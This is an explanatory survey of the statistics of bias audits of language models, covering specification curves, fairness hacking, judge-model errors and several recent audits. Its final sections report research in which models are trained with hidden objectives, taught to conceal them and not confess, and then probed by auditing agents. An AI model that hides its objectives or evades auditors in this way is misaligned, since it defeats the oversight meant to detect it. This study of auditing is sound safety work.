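The first five choices give 72 ways to collect the answers, and the last four give 54 ways to analyse them, so there are 3,888 possible audits. If ethnicity had no effect in any of them, an average of about 194 would be significant at the 5% level. Many audits would share the same answers, so these false alarms would tend to occur together.

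Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that the cost of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment a psychologist can try, but running another version with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. She ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand, varying the model, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, with estimates moving away from the number. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. Part of the range may reflect real differences between models and questions, but a reader who sees only three results cannot tell whether it does.

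The cue an auditor uses to signal a person's group can change the conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. In that study, different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects, and the size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

### Many evaluations of the same system

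In a *multiverse analysis*, the researcher runs every combination of the listed choices and reports the whole distribution of results. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) applied this method to conventional machine-learning models that predict from US census data whether a person has public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as which variables to use and where to set the cut-off, gave 61,440 combinations. They evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The evaluations differed in how they grouped people by race, whether they left out some groups, and which part of the population they used.

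The fairness metric was the *equalized odds difference*, the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates. It runs from 0, for no gap, to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0 under another.

These figures show what a dishonest developer could report, but they exaggerate the uncertainty that an honest auditor faces. Some of the 28 evaluations leave out racial groups, which Simson and colleagues strongly discourage. Others cover only Los Angeles or San Francisco, so they measure something different. When the metric compares every racial group separately, the score is the largest gap between any two groups. The smallest group made up about 0.01% of the training data, so a handful of people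 could push the score close to 1, and part of the spread is probably due to chance.

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) kept the data fixed and varied the attribute and the metric. They use "fairness hacking" to mean selective reporting that makes a system look fair or unfair. An auditor who searches many attributes with one metric faces the familiar multiple-testing problem, which the usual corrections can handle. Searching many metrics for one attribute is harder to correct for, because the metrics measure different things and can disagree even with unlimited data.

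One paper used the example of a model that predicts how much people use medical services. For race, 4 of 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people. The paper also tested three of the metrics with and without a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes in the data. All three showed a significant racial gap before the correction. According to the intervals in the paper's table, only the gap in positive predictions remained significant afterwards, although the text gives this as the gap in error rate.

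The dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, also arose from the choice of metric. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to receive a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, because a program generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of fairness hacking. A larger sample would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness requires.

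Audits of language models disagree in a similar way. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten published or custom-made tests for gender stereotypes about occupations on ten models. They measured how closely the tests agreed in ranking the models with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. Across eight usable tests and nine models, W was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12. The tests had only 12 to 40 items each, and a W below 0.23 would not have been statistically significant, so weak agreement remains possible.

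The direction of the bias depended on the test format. When forced to choose between candidates, the model mostly favoured women, but its free text tended to follow traditional stereotypes. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) also found bias when models had to make a decision but very little when they wrote summaries. An auditor studying hiring decisions should therefore test them directly, because a model that shows no bias in summaries may still make biased decisions.

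Guey and colleagues also report that all eight usable tests detected bias. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they averaged the absolute values of the models' scores. Noise alone makes such an average positive, even if every model is unbiased.

### When another model reads the answers

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the choice of model or prompt changes a statistical conclusion. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example to mark which sentences in a party manifesto are economically right-wing. Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from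 the one based on human labels.

GPT-4o was one of the best models in the study. Its labels showed a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of hypothesis equally gives an overall error rate of 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models.

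An auditor who deliberately selected the model and prompt could distort the results far more. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 98.1% of those with a real difference, at least one combination hid it. With only the seven best models, the figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%. Prompt style explained very little of the variation in errors on average, but an auditor could still try dozens of combinations and report the most convenient result.

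The human-labelled results are estimates, and a p-value that moved from 0.049 to 0.051 would count as an error. Errors were most common near the significance cut-off but remained frequent far from it. Newer models have since overtaken those in the study, so the exact error rates may not apply to current models, although the gains from larger models were shrinking within the study.

In a bias audit, a judge model's errors do most harm when they depend on the attribute. If the judge recognises a share s of approvals and mistakes a share f of rejections for approvals, whichever version it reads, then

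measured bias = (s − f) × true bias

If s is 95% and f is 5%, a 3-point bias shrinks to 2.7 points, and an attribute with no effect still shows none. But suppose the loan model writes more politely to formal applicants, which leads the judge to misread 6% of their rejections, compared with 2% of casual applicants' rejections. If half of each group's letters are rejections and the judge makes no other errors, the audit will show a 2-point bias that does not exist. With 10,000 pairs, 10% of them discordant, this false bias would be more than six standard errors from zero.

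This judge classifies 98% of the letters correctly, so high agreement with people does not protect an audit from false findings. In simulations, Arawjo found that for many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false alarm was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real judge whose agreement with people would usually be called "substantial" produced a highly significant finding that was false. Abeliuk and colleagues likewise warn that in their own audit of chatbot advice, the model that evaluated the answers might itself have treated the user profiles differently.

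Arawjo's remedy is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. In its simplest form,

corrected bias = judge's bias over all pairs − average of (judge's score − human score) over the labelled pairs

If people labelled 500 of the pairs in the loan example, the correction would remove the false 2 points on average, but the minimum detectable effect would rise from about 0.9 to 2.6 points because the human labels would then limit precision. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off with two related corrections, which reduced false alarms to the intended level but increased misses by up to 60 percentage points.

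### Choosing the analysis that shows no bias

A developer who wants a clean result has as much freedom to choose the analysis as an auditor who wants a finding. Take the audit in which the model approved only the formal version in 65 pairs and only the casual version in 35. Suppose that in 30 of those 65 pairs, the model declined to decide on the casual version instead of rejecting it. If the developer drops pairs with a refusal, 35 flips remain in each direction and the measured bias disappears. If refusals count as rejections, the measured bias is 3 points. The better choice depends on what happens to the applicant. If the lender gives no loan without an approval, a refusal has the same effect as a rejection, and dropping those pairs hides part of the harm.

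Refusals can also determine which models an audit covers. Guey and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4 out of their main comparison of rankings because it refused every question in the hiring test.

Hiding a moderate bias can be easier than inventing one. If an attribute has no effect, someone who runs five separate audits has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. If the attribute has a 3-point effect and each audit has 85% power, the chance that at least one of the five finds nothing significant is 56%. A developer can raise that chance by using fewer pairs. Readers of a reassuring report therefore need to know which other audits the developer ran.

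### Reading a specification curve

A *specification* is one complete set of analysis choices, and a *specification curve* shows the estimates from many specifications in order of size. The usual graph plots each estimate with its confidence interval and marks the choices that produced it in a grid underneath. The table gives the same information for eight invented versions of the ethnicity audit. A positive number means the model favours the minority version.

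| Estimate (points) | 95% interval | Signal | Refusals | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9 to 2.1 | name | dropped | keywords |
| 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.4 | name | dropped | judge |
| 0.9 | −1.1 to 2.9 | stated | dropped | judge |
| 1.2 | −0.8 to 3.2 | stated | dropped | keywords |
| 2.3 | 0.3 to 4.3 | name | rejection | keywords |
| 2.6 | 0.6 to 4.6 | name | rejection | judge |
| 3.1 | 1.1 to 5.1 | stated | rejection | judge |
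| 3.4 | 1.4 to 5.4 | stated | rejection | keywords |

All eight estimates are positive and four are significant, but their size depends mostly on how the auditor handles refusals. The four lowest estimates come from dropping refusals, and the four highest from counting them as rejections. The choice of signal affects the estimate less, and the choice of reader hardly affects it. An auditor who sees this pattern should find out how the lender treats refusals.

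The eight results reuse the same applications, so they are not independent evidence. To test the whole curve, the auditor can apply the maxT method's random swaps to all specifications at once and count the significant results after each round. If fewer than 5% of rounds produce at least as many significant results as the real data, chance is unlikely to explain the whole set.

Recent studies use AI agents to generate the specifications. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) includes football data used to study whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Agents given one human team's documented method were free to deviate from it, but their estimates clustered around the team's own. The detailed description seems to have removed much of the variation. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) re-analysed published papers and plotted each new estimate as a ratio to the published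 one. Under each curve, it marked the three kinds of choice that most often overturned the original result.

A common objection to specification curves is that they average good analyses with bad ones. In the table, the mean and median of the eight estimates are both 1.75 points. If the lender treats refusals as rejections, the four specifications that drop refusals measure the wrong thing, and the other four give estimates from 2.3 to 3.4 points. The average of all eight then understates the bias, and only half of the results are significant, although all four relevant ones are. A developer could lower that share further by adding twelve more specifications that drop refusals. If none of the twelve were significant, only 4 of 20 results would be.

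*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) partly answers the objection by screening. Its agents produced 4,392 specifications for a survey question about immigration and support for welfare, and the curve includes only those that passed an independent review of their methods. Such screening can remove mistakes, but a technically sound analysis may still answer the wrong question. Baumann and colleagues limited their study to plausible combinations and weighted them equally to avoid guessing which ones researchers prefer. Equal weighting is reasonable for estimating how often researchers go wrong, but an audit of one lender addresses a specific question, so some specifications deserve no weight.

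The specification curve is therefore most useful for finding which choices change the result. Its average means little unless all the specifications are equally good ways to answer the same question. The curve also covers only the choices someone thought to include. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect measured safety, lists 29 planned dimensions of analysis, which would allow more than 500 million combinations even with only two options each. Its main curve has 18 specifications and an exploratory one has 384, and the paper states that both cover only part of the possible analyses. The auditor has to fix the list of specifications before seeing the results, because otherwise the results could influence which ones are included.

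## What audits of language models found, and how well their statistics support it

Arcuschin and colleagues had a program do most of the audit, which limited the choices an auditor can make after seeing results. The program proposes attributes, writes the counterfactual pairs and tests them under fixed rules. The seven models they audited, all from 2025, made about 2.3 million decisions on edited applications. The study cost about $5,000 in model calls, or $97 for each of the 52 biases it reported.

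### How the program searched

The program worked on three tasks, using 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. For each task, it sorted the texts into ten groups of similar applications and took three from each. OpenAI's o3 model read these 30 and listed attributes that a biased person might respond to. Because o3 never saw the audited models' decisions, they could not influence which attributes it listed. A correction for the number of attributes tested therefore accounts for the whole search.

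The model proposed 647 attributes. The program removed 91 duplicates, and the quality check removed another 235 because their two versions also differed in other ways. Some of the removed attributes were important. For example, the program made a job applicant look older by adding early jobs, but this also added experience, so the audit had to drop that test of age bias.

A bias also had to be hidden. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the audited model's reasoning, and the program discarded any attribute cited as a reason in more than 30% of the answers. The judge checked the answers to unedited applications first and the discordant pairs later. This filter removes some of the largest effects. In one hiring test, flawless English raised acceptances by 21.5 percentage points, but the model cited language in 79% of its answers, so the bias did not count as hidden. The average of 3.4 points therefore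 covers only biases that passed the filter. The judge agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 samples. When they disagreed, it was usually the judge that marked a citation, so the filter probably discarded some hidden biases too.

The remaining attributes went through McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs each, with a Bonferroni correction and early stopping. The size of the correction is not entirely clear, because the power analysis gives 30 to 190 attributes per model, but the paper's tables of discarded attributes imply between 10 and 99 tests in each run.

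### The 52 biases

The table shows how many of the seven models had at least one significant hidden bias of each kind, with the range of published effect sizes in percentage points.

| Task | Favours women | Favours ethnic or religious minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models (2.8 to 5.1) | 5 models (2.7 to 5.1) | Spanish: 1 model (4.0) |
| Loans | 5 models (1.5 to 2.8) | 2 models (2.0 to 6.0) | good English: 3 models (2.1 to 4.8); formal tone: 2 models (3.3 to 4.4) |
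| Admissions | 3 models (2.6 to 6.0) | 4 models (2.6 to 5.8) | none |

All 46 biases related to gender, race, ethnicity or religion favoured women or minorities. Many are different versions of the same attribute tested on the same model, so they are not independent, and it is safer to count models. All seven models favoured women in at least one task, and six favoured minorities. If each model were equally likely to favour either side, the two-sided p-value would be 0.016 for seven out of seven and 0.031 for six out of six.

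Even this count somewhat overstates the evidence, because every model received the same edited applications. If the language model that wrote the pairs had made the female versions slightly more persuasive, all seven models could have favoured women for that reason. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that agreement across models and data sets makes this unlikely. Agreement across the three tasks supports their argument better than agreement across models, because each task had its own pairs, although the same language model wrote them all. Many of the gender pairs changed only a name or pronoun, which leaves little room for other differences.

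They hypothesize that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination. The hiring task used only one occupation, so it cannot show whether the models would also favour women applying for nursing jobs.

The number of biases found in each model is a poor measure of how biased it is. GPT-4.1 had the most, with 12, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest, with three. Grok mentions applicants' race and gender unusually often, so the filter removed many attributes that counted as hidden in other models. GPT-4.1's total includes the smallest bias in the study, 1.5 points in loans. With at most 2,500 pairs and about 80 tests, a bias that small can be significant only if fewer than 5% of pairs are discordant, so the same bias in a less consistent model would have gone undetected.

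### Why a third of the intervals include zero

Arcuschin and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the 52 biases they report, and only 35 of the intervals exclude zero. All 52 should, because every bias passed a much stricter test than the usual 5% level. They take the result to mean that a majority of the biases are not merely noise, which would leave the other 17 in doubt.

The likely explanation is that the intervals come from the method the paper names, Agresti-Caffo, which compares two independent groups, while the p-values come from a paired test. The intervals therefore include the differences between strong and weak applications that pairing removes.

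The paired interval can be recovered from the published numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 6.0 points more often over 1,490 pairs, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³. That p-value corresponds to a test statistic of about 7.3 standard errors. McNemar's statistic, before squaring, is (b − c)/√(b + c), where b and c are the flips in each direction. The bias implies that b − c is about 89, so

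b + c ≈ (89/7.3)² ≈ 150

This is 10% of the pairs, split about 120 to 30. The paired standard error is √((0.10 − 0.06²)/1,490), or 0.8 points, which gives an interval of about 4.4 to 7.6 points. The printed interval, 2.7 to 9.3 points, is twice as wide. The same calculation works for other findings with a published p-value.

| Finding | Pairs | Bias (points) | Printed interval | Paired interval |
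|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, minority ethnicity, loans | 1,490 | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, formal tone, loans | 1,490 | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 | 2.9 to 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, female, admissions | 1,290 | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B, Spanish, hiring | 1,175 | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, good English, loans | 2,191 | 3.5 | 1.1 to 6.0 | 2.2 to 4.8 |

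The paired intervals are still too narrow because they are calculated as if each bias were the only one tested. An interval adjusted for testing all 84 attributes in Claude's loan run would extend from about 3.2 to 8.8 points. That is still well above zero, and nearly as wide as the printed interval, though for a different reason.

### What the audit could miss

Arcuschin and colleagues assumed that 20% of pairs are discordant when they calculated the minimum detectable effect. The recovered figures in the five examples are lower, between 8% and 16%, so the last column repeats the calculation for 10%. All effects are in percentage points.

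| Pairs | 5% level, 20% discordant | 0.1% level, 20% discordant | 0.1% level, 10% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| 800 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

The audit was therefore somewhat more sensitive than the paper claims, but it still had little chance of finding small biases. If 10% of pairs are discordant, the full set of 1,336 résumés gives about 53% power to detect a 3-point bias and 14% for a 2-point bias. The 2,500 loan applications give about 91% for a 3-point bias and 40% for a 2-point bias. The number of biases found differs between the tasks partly because of these differences in power.

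The study's own check on wording shows that a result of "not significant" was little evidence that an attribute had no effect. The check tested nine hiring attributes on Gemma 3 12B. The four that had been significant in other models had an average effect of 1.6 points, and the five that had not been significant had an average effect of 2.0 points. Willingness to relocate, which the audit had not reported as a bias, raised acceptances by 2.2 to 3.1 points in all three sets of variants.

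Low statistical power also weakens a comparison with earlier research. Arcuschin and colleagues took the demographic categories from SALT, a benchmark that had found gender, racial and religious biases in debates and career advice, and tested them in loan decisions by Gemma 2 9B. None had a significant effect, and they concluded that bias may depend on the task. But they tested 281 attributes, so the cut-off for significance was p = 0.00018. Female applicants gained 2.2 points (p = 0.003) and one version of African-American identity gained 1.8 (p = 0.002). These could easily be real biases that the audit lacked the power to confirm. The one attribute that the paper lists as significant in this test, a lower loan relative to income, also misses the cut-off, with a printed p-value of 0.001.

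Another inconsistency affects what the study can show about honesty. According to an appendix, 460 combinations of model and hiring attribute "reached statistical significance" before the later filter. But exactly 460 combinations passed the first filter, and many of them are classified elsewhere in the paper as not significant. The count therefore seems to include every combination tested.

The same apparent error appears in a comparison of QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, with a conventionally trained model from the same base. The paper reports that the models openly cited 97.0% and 97.2% of their significant biases, and infers that reasoning training did not make explanations more faithful. QwQ's figure is 96 out of 99, but 99 is again the number of attributes that passed the first filter, and 25 of the 96 had failed to reach significance, so the comparison does not support a conclusion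 about faithfulness either way.

### Five seeds and 80 planted biases

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the loan audit of Gemma 3 12B with five random seeds to see whether the program would find the same biases each time. All five runs found a bias towards women, and four found biases towards good English and formal writing. Only two found a bias towards minority ethnicity. Each bias had the same direction in every run that found it.

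The share of runs that find a bias is an estimate of the audit's chance of finding it, but with five runs the estimate is very rough. Finding the bias in two of five runs is compatible with any chance from about 5% to 85%, and finding it in all five is compatible with any chance above about 48%. A run can also exclude a bias because the judge decides that the model cited it, so low agreement between runs does not always mean low statistical power.

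The runs used the same loan applications and model, so they show that the findings do not depend much on the program's random choices, but not that the biases would appear in another lender's applications. The test also counted two runs as agreeing if they found any bias in the same category. Gender had several versions, so it had several chances to appear in each run.

In another test, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. For each of 20 attributes, they told the model to favour one side or the other, either secretly or while openly citing the attribute, which gave 40 secret cases and 40 open ones. The program found 34 of the secret biases (85%), identified their direction correctly each time, and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. The 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is 71% to 93%, though the secret cases are not fully independent because each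 attribute appears twice among them.

All six misses occurred because the judge classified the attribute as one the model had cited. None came from a lack of statistical power. The model had been instructed to approve every application on one side and reject every application on the other, which should create a far larger bias than the 1.5 to 6.0 points found in the main audit. The test shows that the program can distinguish strong hidden biases from openly stated ones, but the 85% does not apply to a 3-point bias. The test also included no unbiased cases, so it provides no false-alarm rate.

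### One guarantee for each of 21 runs

The Bonferroni correction applies separately within each of the 21 runs, so a false alarm somewhere in the study would not be surprising. But the correction limits false alarms to an average of 0.05 per run, which should mean about one at most across the study. The general pattern would hardly change if one or two of the 52 biases were false.

A reader who picks the most interesting result from all 21 runs needs a stricter p-value cut-off. The tables of discarded attributes imply about 1,190 tests in total, so a single Bonferroni correction would set the cut-off at about 0.00004. The paper gives exact p-values for six of the main findings. Five would pass, including Claude's preferences for ethnic and religious minorities, but Gemini's preference for women in admissions would not, because its p-value is 0.00012.

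These calculations account only for chance, not for faults in the edited applications. They apply to one set of instructions per task, and every application came from one of three data sets, two of them invented.

### Police calls, a simulated crisis and requests for power

Other recent audits test attributes that the researchers chose themselves. They differ most in what they count as an independent observation.

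Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, asked eleven models to assign one of five priority levels to emergency calls. They wrote 15 pairs of calls, five each for religious appearance, gender and race, in English and Mandarin. In one pair a man leaves a backpack in a subway station, and only one version marks him as Muslim. Each model answered each version 30 times in each language, which gave 19,800 answers in total.

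The 30 answers contain less information than 30 independent answers would. The researchers set the temperature to zero and used each of ten combinations of opening and closing phrases three times. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, there are only ten distinct observations. Treating them as 30 makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7, which would raise the false-alarm rate of a simple 5% test to about 26%. The researchers also used a test for independent groups on matched calls, which tends to make the standard error too large. The printed p-values could therefore be too low or too high.

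The stated power has the same problem. The smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power was 0.74 standard deviations with 30 answers per version, and about 1.3 with ten. The paper reports no correction for testing 330 combinations of model, call and language.

Some of the overall results depend on a few models. In one pair, about a man loitering near a monument, marking the man as Muslim lowered the average priority in Mandarin by 0.26 levels, with a reported p-value below 0.001. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 2.0 levels and DeepSeek V3.2 by 1.5, so the other nine models must have raised it slightly on average. If each model counts as one observation, the p-value is at least 0.27, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general, though it is good evidence about those two.

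The finding that ambiguous calls produce more bias is better supported. The average absolute difference between versions was 0.207 levels for the nine ambiguous calls and 0.015 for the six calls about violence in progress. Guey and colleagues tested this as if all 330 combinations were independent, but there are only 15 calls. If the six violent calls had the six smallest average differences, as the description suggests, an exact rank test on the calls would still give a p-value of 0.0004. The models gave nearly all the violent calls the same high priority, so changing the attribute was unlikely to change the label. A loan audit would have the same problem with applicants whom a model almost always approves.

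*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) had six models play different countries and institutions in an invented maritime crisis, with ten games in English and ten in Turkish. Another model rated how threatening each statement was. The statistical test used one average per model and game, which is a more suitable unit than the single statement because statements within a game depend on each other. An earlier version of the study had used one long game in each language. It found Mistral Large less willing to make concessions in Turkish than in English, while the new version found it more willing. The reversal may come from the earlier version's use of a single game per language, but a change to the model could also explain it.

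Ten games per language give little power. After a Holm correction for 12 tests, Mehmetcik estimates 88% power to detect a very large difference (a Cliff's δ of 0.8) and about 18% to detect a medium one. The paper reports three significant changes in threatening language in Turkish. Llama 4 became more threatening (p = 0.002), while Gemini 3.1 Pro (p = 0.005) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.006) became less so. But Holm's cut-offs for the three smallest p-values are 0.0042, 0.0045 and 0.0050. Llama's result passes and DeepSeek's fails. Gemini's also fails, unless its unrounded p-value is just below its cut-off.

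Even the Llama result does not isolate the effect of language on Llama. All six models played in the same games, so Llama may have reacted to what the others wrote in Turkish. It also always played the country modelled on Greece, in a dispute with one modelled on Turkey.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for claims about models in general. The researchers asked 24 models for help with gaining power or taking it from others, for example by displacing a superior at work. They varied the nationalities of the user and the person affected, the language, and whether the user was an AI agent. Each model answered 20,664 requests once, for a total of 495,936 answers. The main tests allow each request to have its own refusal rate and each model to have its own effect, so the standard errors reflect the disagreement among the 24 models. The researchers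 control the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

Martorell and colleagues also solve a problem that affects any average of absolute biases. If b requests change towards refusal and c change away from it, the measured bias is (b − c)/(b + c). When every change is random, the absolute value of this bias still averages about 0.8/√(b + c), so an unbiased model with 100 changes would score about 0.08. They subtract the score expected by chance. After this correction, the average bias between the American and Chinese sides was 0.14 for requests about power, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.19. When they swapped two neutral countries as a check, the result was −0.004, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.04.

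The nationality effect was small in absolute terms, with refusal rates for the two sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. Models were more willing to help users weaken someone on the American side than someone on the Chinese side, and the researchers detected no difference in this between American and Chinese models. A judge model identified refusals, and its input included the nationality of the person affected. It agreed with the majority of human labels on 88% of 60 answers, but 60 answers are too few to rule out a judging bias of 1 or 2 percentage points. The researchers found no nationality bias in control requests unrelated to power, which makes a general bias in the judge less likely.

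The table compares these audits with the one by Arcuschin and colleagues.

| Audit | Models | Items | Unit in the main test | Correction | Stated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 7 | 766 to 2,500 pairs per attribute | pair | Bonferroni within each run | about 4 to 5 points |
| Guey and colleagues | 11 | 15 pairs of calls in two languages | answer | none reported | 0.74 standard deviations |
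| Mehmetcik | 6 | 10 games per language | game | Holm, 12 tests | Cliff's δ of 0.8 (88% power) |
| Martorell and colleagues | 24 | 768 requests in several versions | request, with effects varying by model | Benjamini-Hochberg | neutral check within ±0.04 |

The audit of chatbot advice by Abeliuk and colleagues did not correct for multiple testing across its nine domains, so a difference in one domain is a reason for a further test. The same difference in one of the other audits may already have passed a correction.

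### Where independent audits agree

The preference for women is the best-supported demographic finding. Arcuschin and colleagues report that Karvonen and Marks (2025) had already found gender and racial biases in hiring by testing attributes they chose by hand. The effects in that earlier study were larger, at 6 to 12 points, and its results suggest that letting a model reason before it answers reduces the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues reused its résumés, so the two studies are not fully independent.

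In the comparison of ten tests of occupational stereotypes, models that had to choose between candidates mostly favoured women, but free text tended to follow traditional gender roles, so the preference may be limited to explicit decisions. In the emergency calls, Guey and colleagues found that six of the eleven models in English, and seven in Mandarin, gave higher priority to a woman followed home at night than to a man. None did the opposite. Sign tests on the models give p-values of 0.03 for English and 0.016 for Mandarin before any correction. A higher priority for a female victim may reflect a judgement about risk, so it is only indirect support for a preference for women in hiring.

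The evidence on race is less consistent. Arcuschin and colleagues found advantages for minorities in 11 of their 21 runs. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no gap between Black and White names when five models ranked job applicants, and their larger sample ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 rank positions. The two studies may still be compatible, because an upper limit on a penalty does not rule out an advantage, and a small change in acceptance rates may not show in a ranking of four people.

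In the emergency calls, seven of eleven models lowered the priority in English when the person following the caller was a Black man, and one raised it. When the call was about an aggressive Black man outside a bar, five models raised the priority and none lowered it. The effect of race seems to depend on the situation, but five pairs of calls are too few to show how.

Audits that compared languages found that the effect of language differs between models. Martorell and colleagues found large differences in refusal between languages within each model, but these mostly cancelled out across models. Mehmetcik found that threatening language also changed in both directions. In the emergency calls, the average gender effect was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the race effect was about half as large. An auditor who tests a model only in English therefore cannot assume that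 the result will hold in another language, or that another model will change in the same way.

The biases found by the automated search have much less outside support. A preference for formal writing appeared in loan decisions by both Gemma models and by the conventionally trained model from the QwQ comparison, but a hiring test found a non-significant effect of 1.3 points in the opposite direction. The preference for Spanish speakers was significant only in QwQ-32B. In a follow-up with 200 pairs each, four other models favoured Spanish speakers by 3.5 to 5.0 points, compared with −0.5 to 2.0 points for French. Arcuschin and colleagues see this as a sign that the models respond more to ethnicity than to language skills. None of these results survived the correction for multiple tests, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between Spanish and French. If 20% of pairs are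 discordant, a test with 200 pairs can reliably detect only biases of about 9 points or more, even without a correction.

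## Tests on models that were given a known bias

When auditors test a model in use, they cannot measure their error rates, because nobody knows which biases the model really has. If they report eight biases, they do not know which of the eight are false or how many others they missed. Power calculations cover only errors due to chance, not how often the auditors fail to think of the right attribute or how often a judge model rejects a real finding.

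Researchers can measure both kinds of error by training a behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Arcuschin and colleagues ran one such test, but the biases they planted were all very large, and they included no unbiased cases. Most other tests come from AI safety research, where the planted behaviours include flattery and sabotage. Few of these are biases in decisions, but their error rates also have to be estimated from a handful of cases.

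### One hidden objective, four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game* of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model on 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to hide what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams still discovered the model's objective.

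With three of four teams succeeding, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%, so the result rules out very little. More teams would narrow the interval, but they would all be examining the same model, so even a precise rate might not apply to another one.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that can replay a game from scratch as often as needed, whereas people can't replay it once they know the answer. One agent solved the Marks game in 13% of runs, and a procedure that combined the findings of many parallel runs solved it 42% of the time. Four independent runs with a 13% success rate would include at least one correct answer 43% of the time, so a gain of this size does not require any single run to be better, although the procedure must still pick out the correct answer. Anthropic also developed the agent on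 the same model it used for the test, which may make both figures too high.

A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. This task is like testing one attribute chosen in advance, which is easier than a search. The 88% figure also does not separate misses from false alarms. A third agent searched without being told what to look for and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours (95% interval, 35% to 93%), but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

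### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another model writes many openings for the target model to continue.

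If the 896 runs that used ordinary chat were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 32% to 39%. But the runs cover only 14 behaviours, and some are far easier to find than others. The agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. If success rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between behaviours, the interval for behaviours in general runs from about 18% to 53%. More runs of the same behaviours would hardly narrow it, just as more names hardly help an audit with too few sentence templates.

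Individual results also need a correction for the number of comparisons. In one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.016. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 672 combinations of model and added tool, so several such results could arise by chance. The model was also one of 12 they had used to tune their tools. Three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the same model, with p-values below 0.00001, and those differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 672 combinations.

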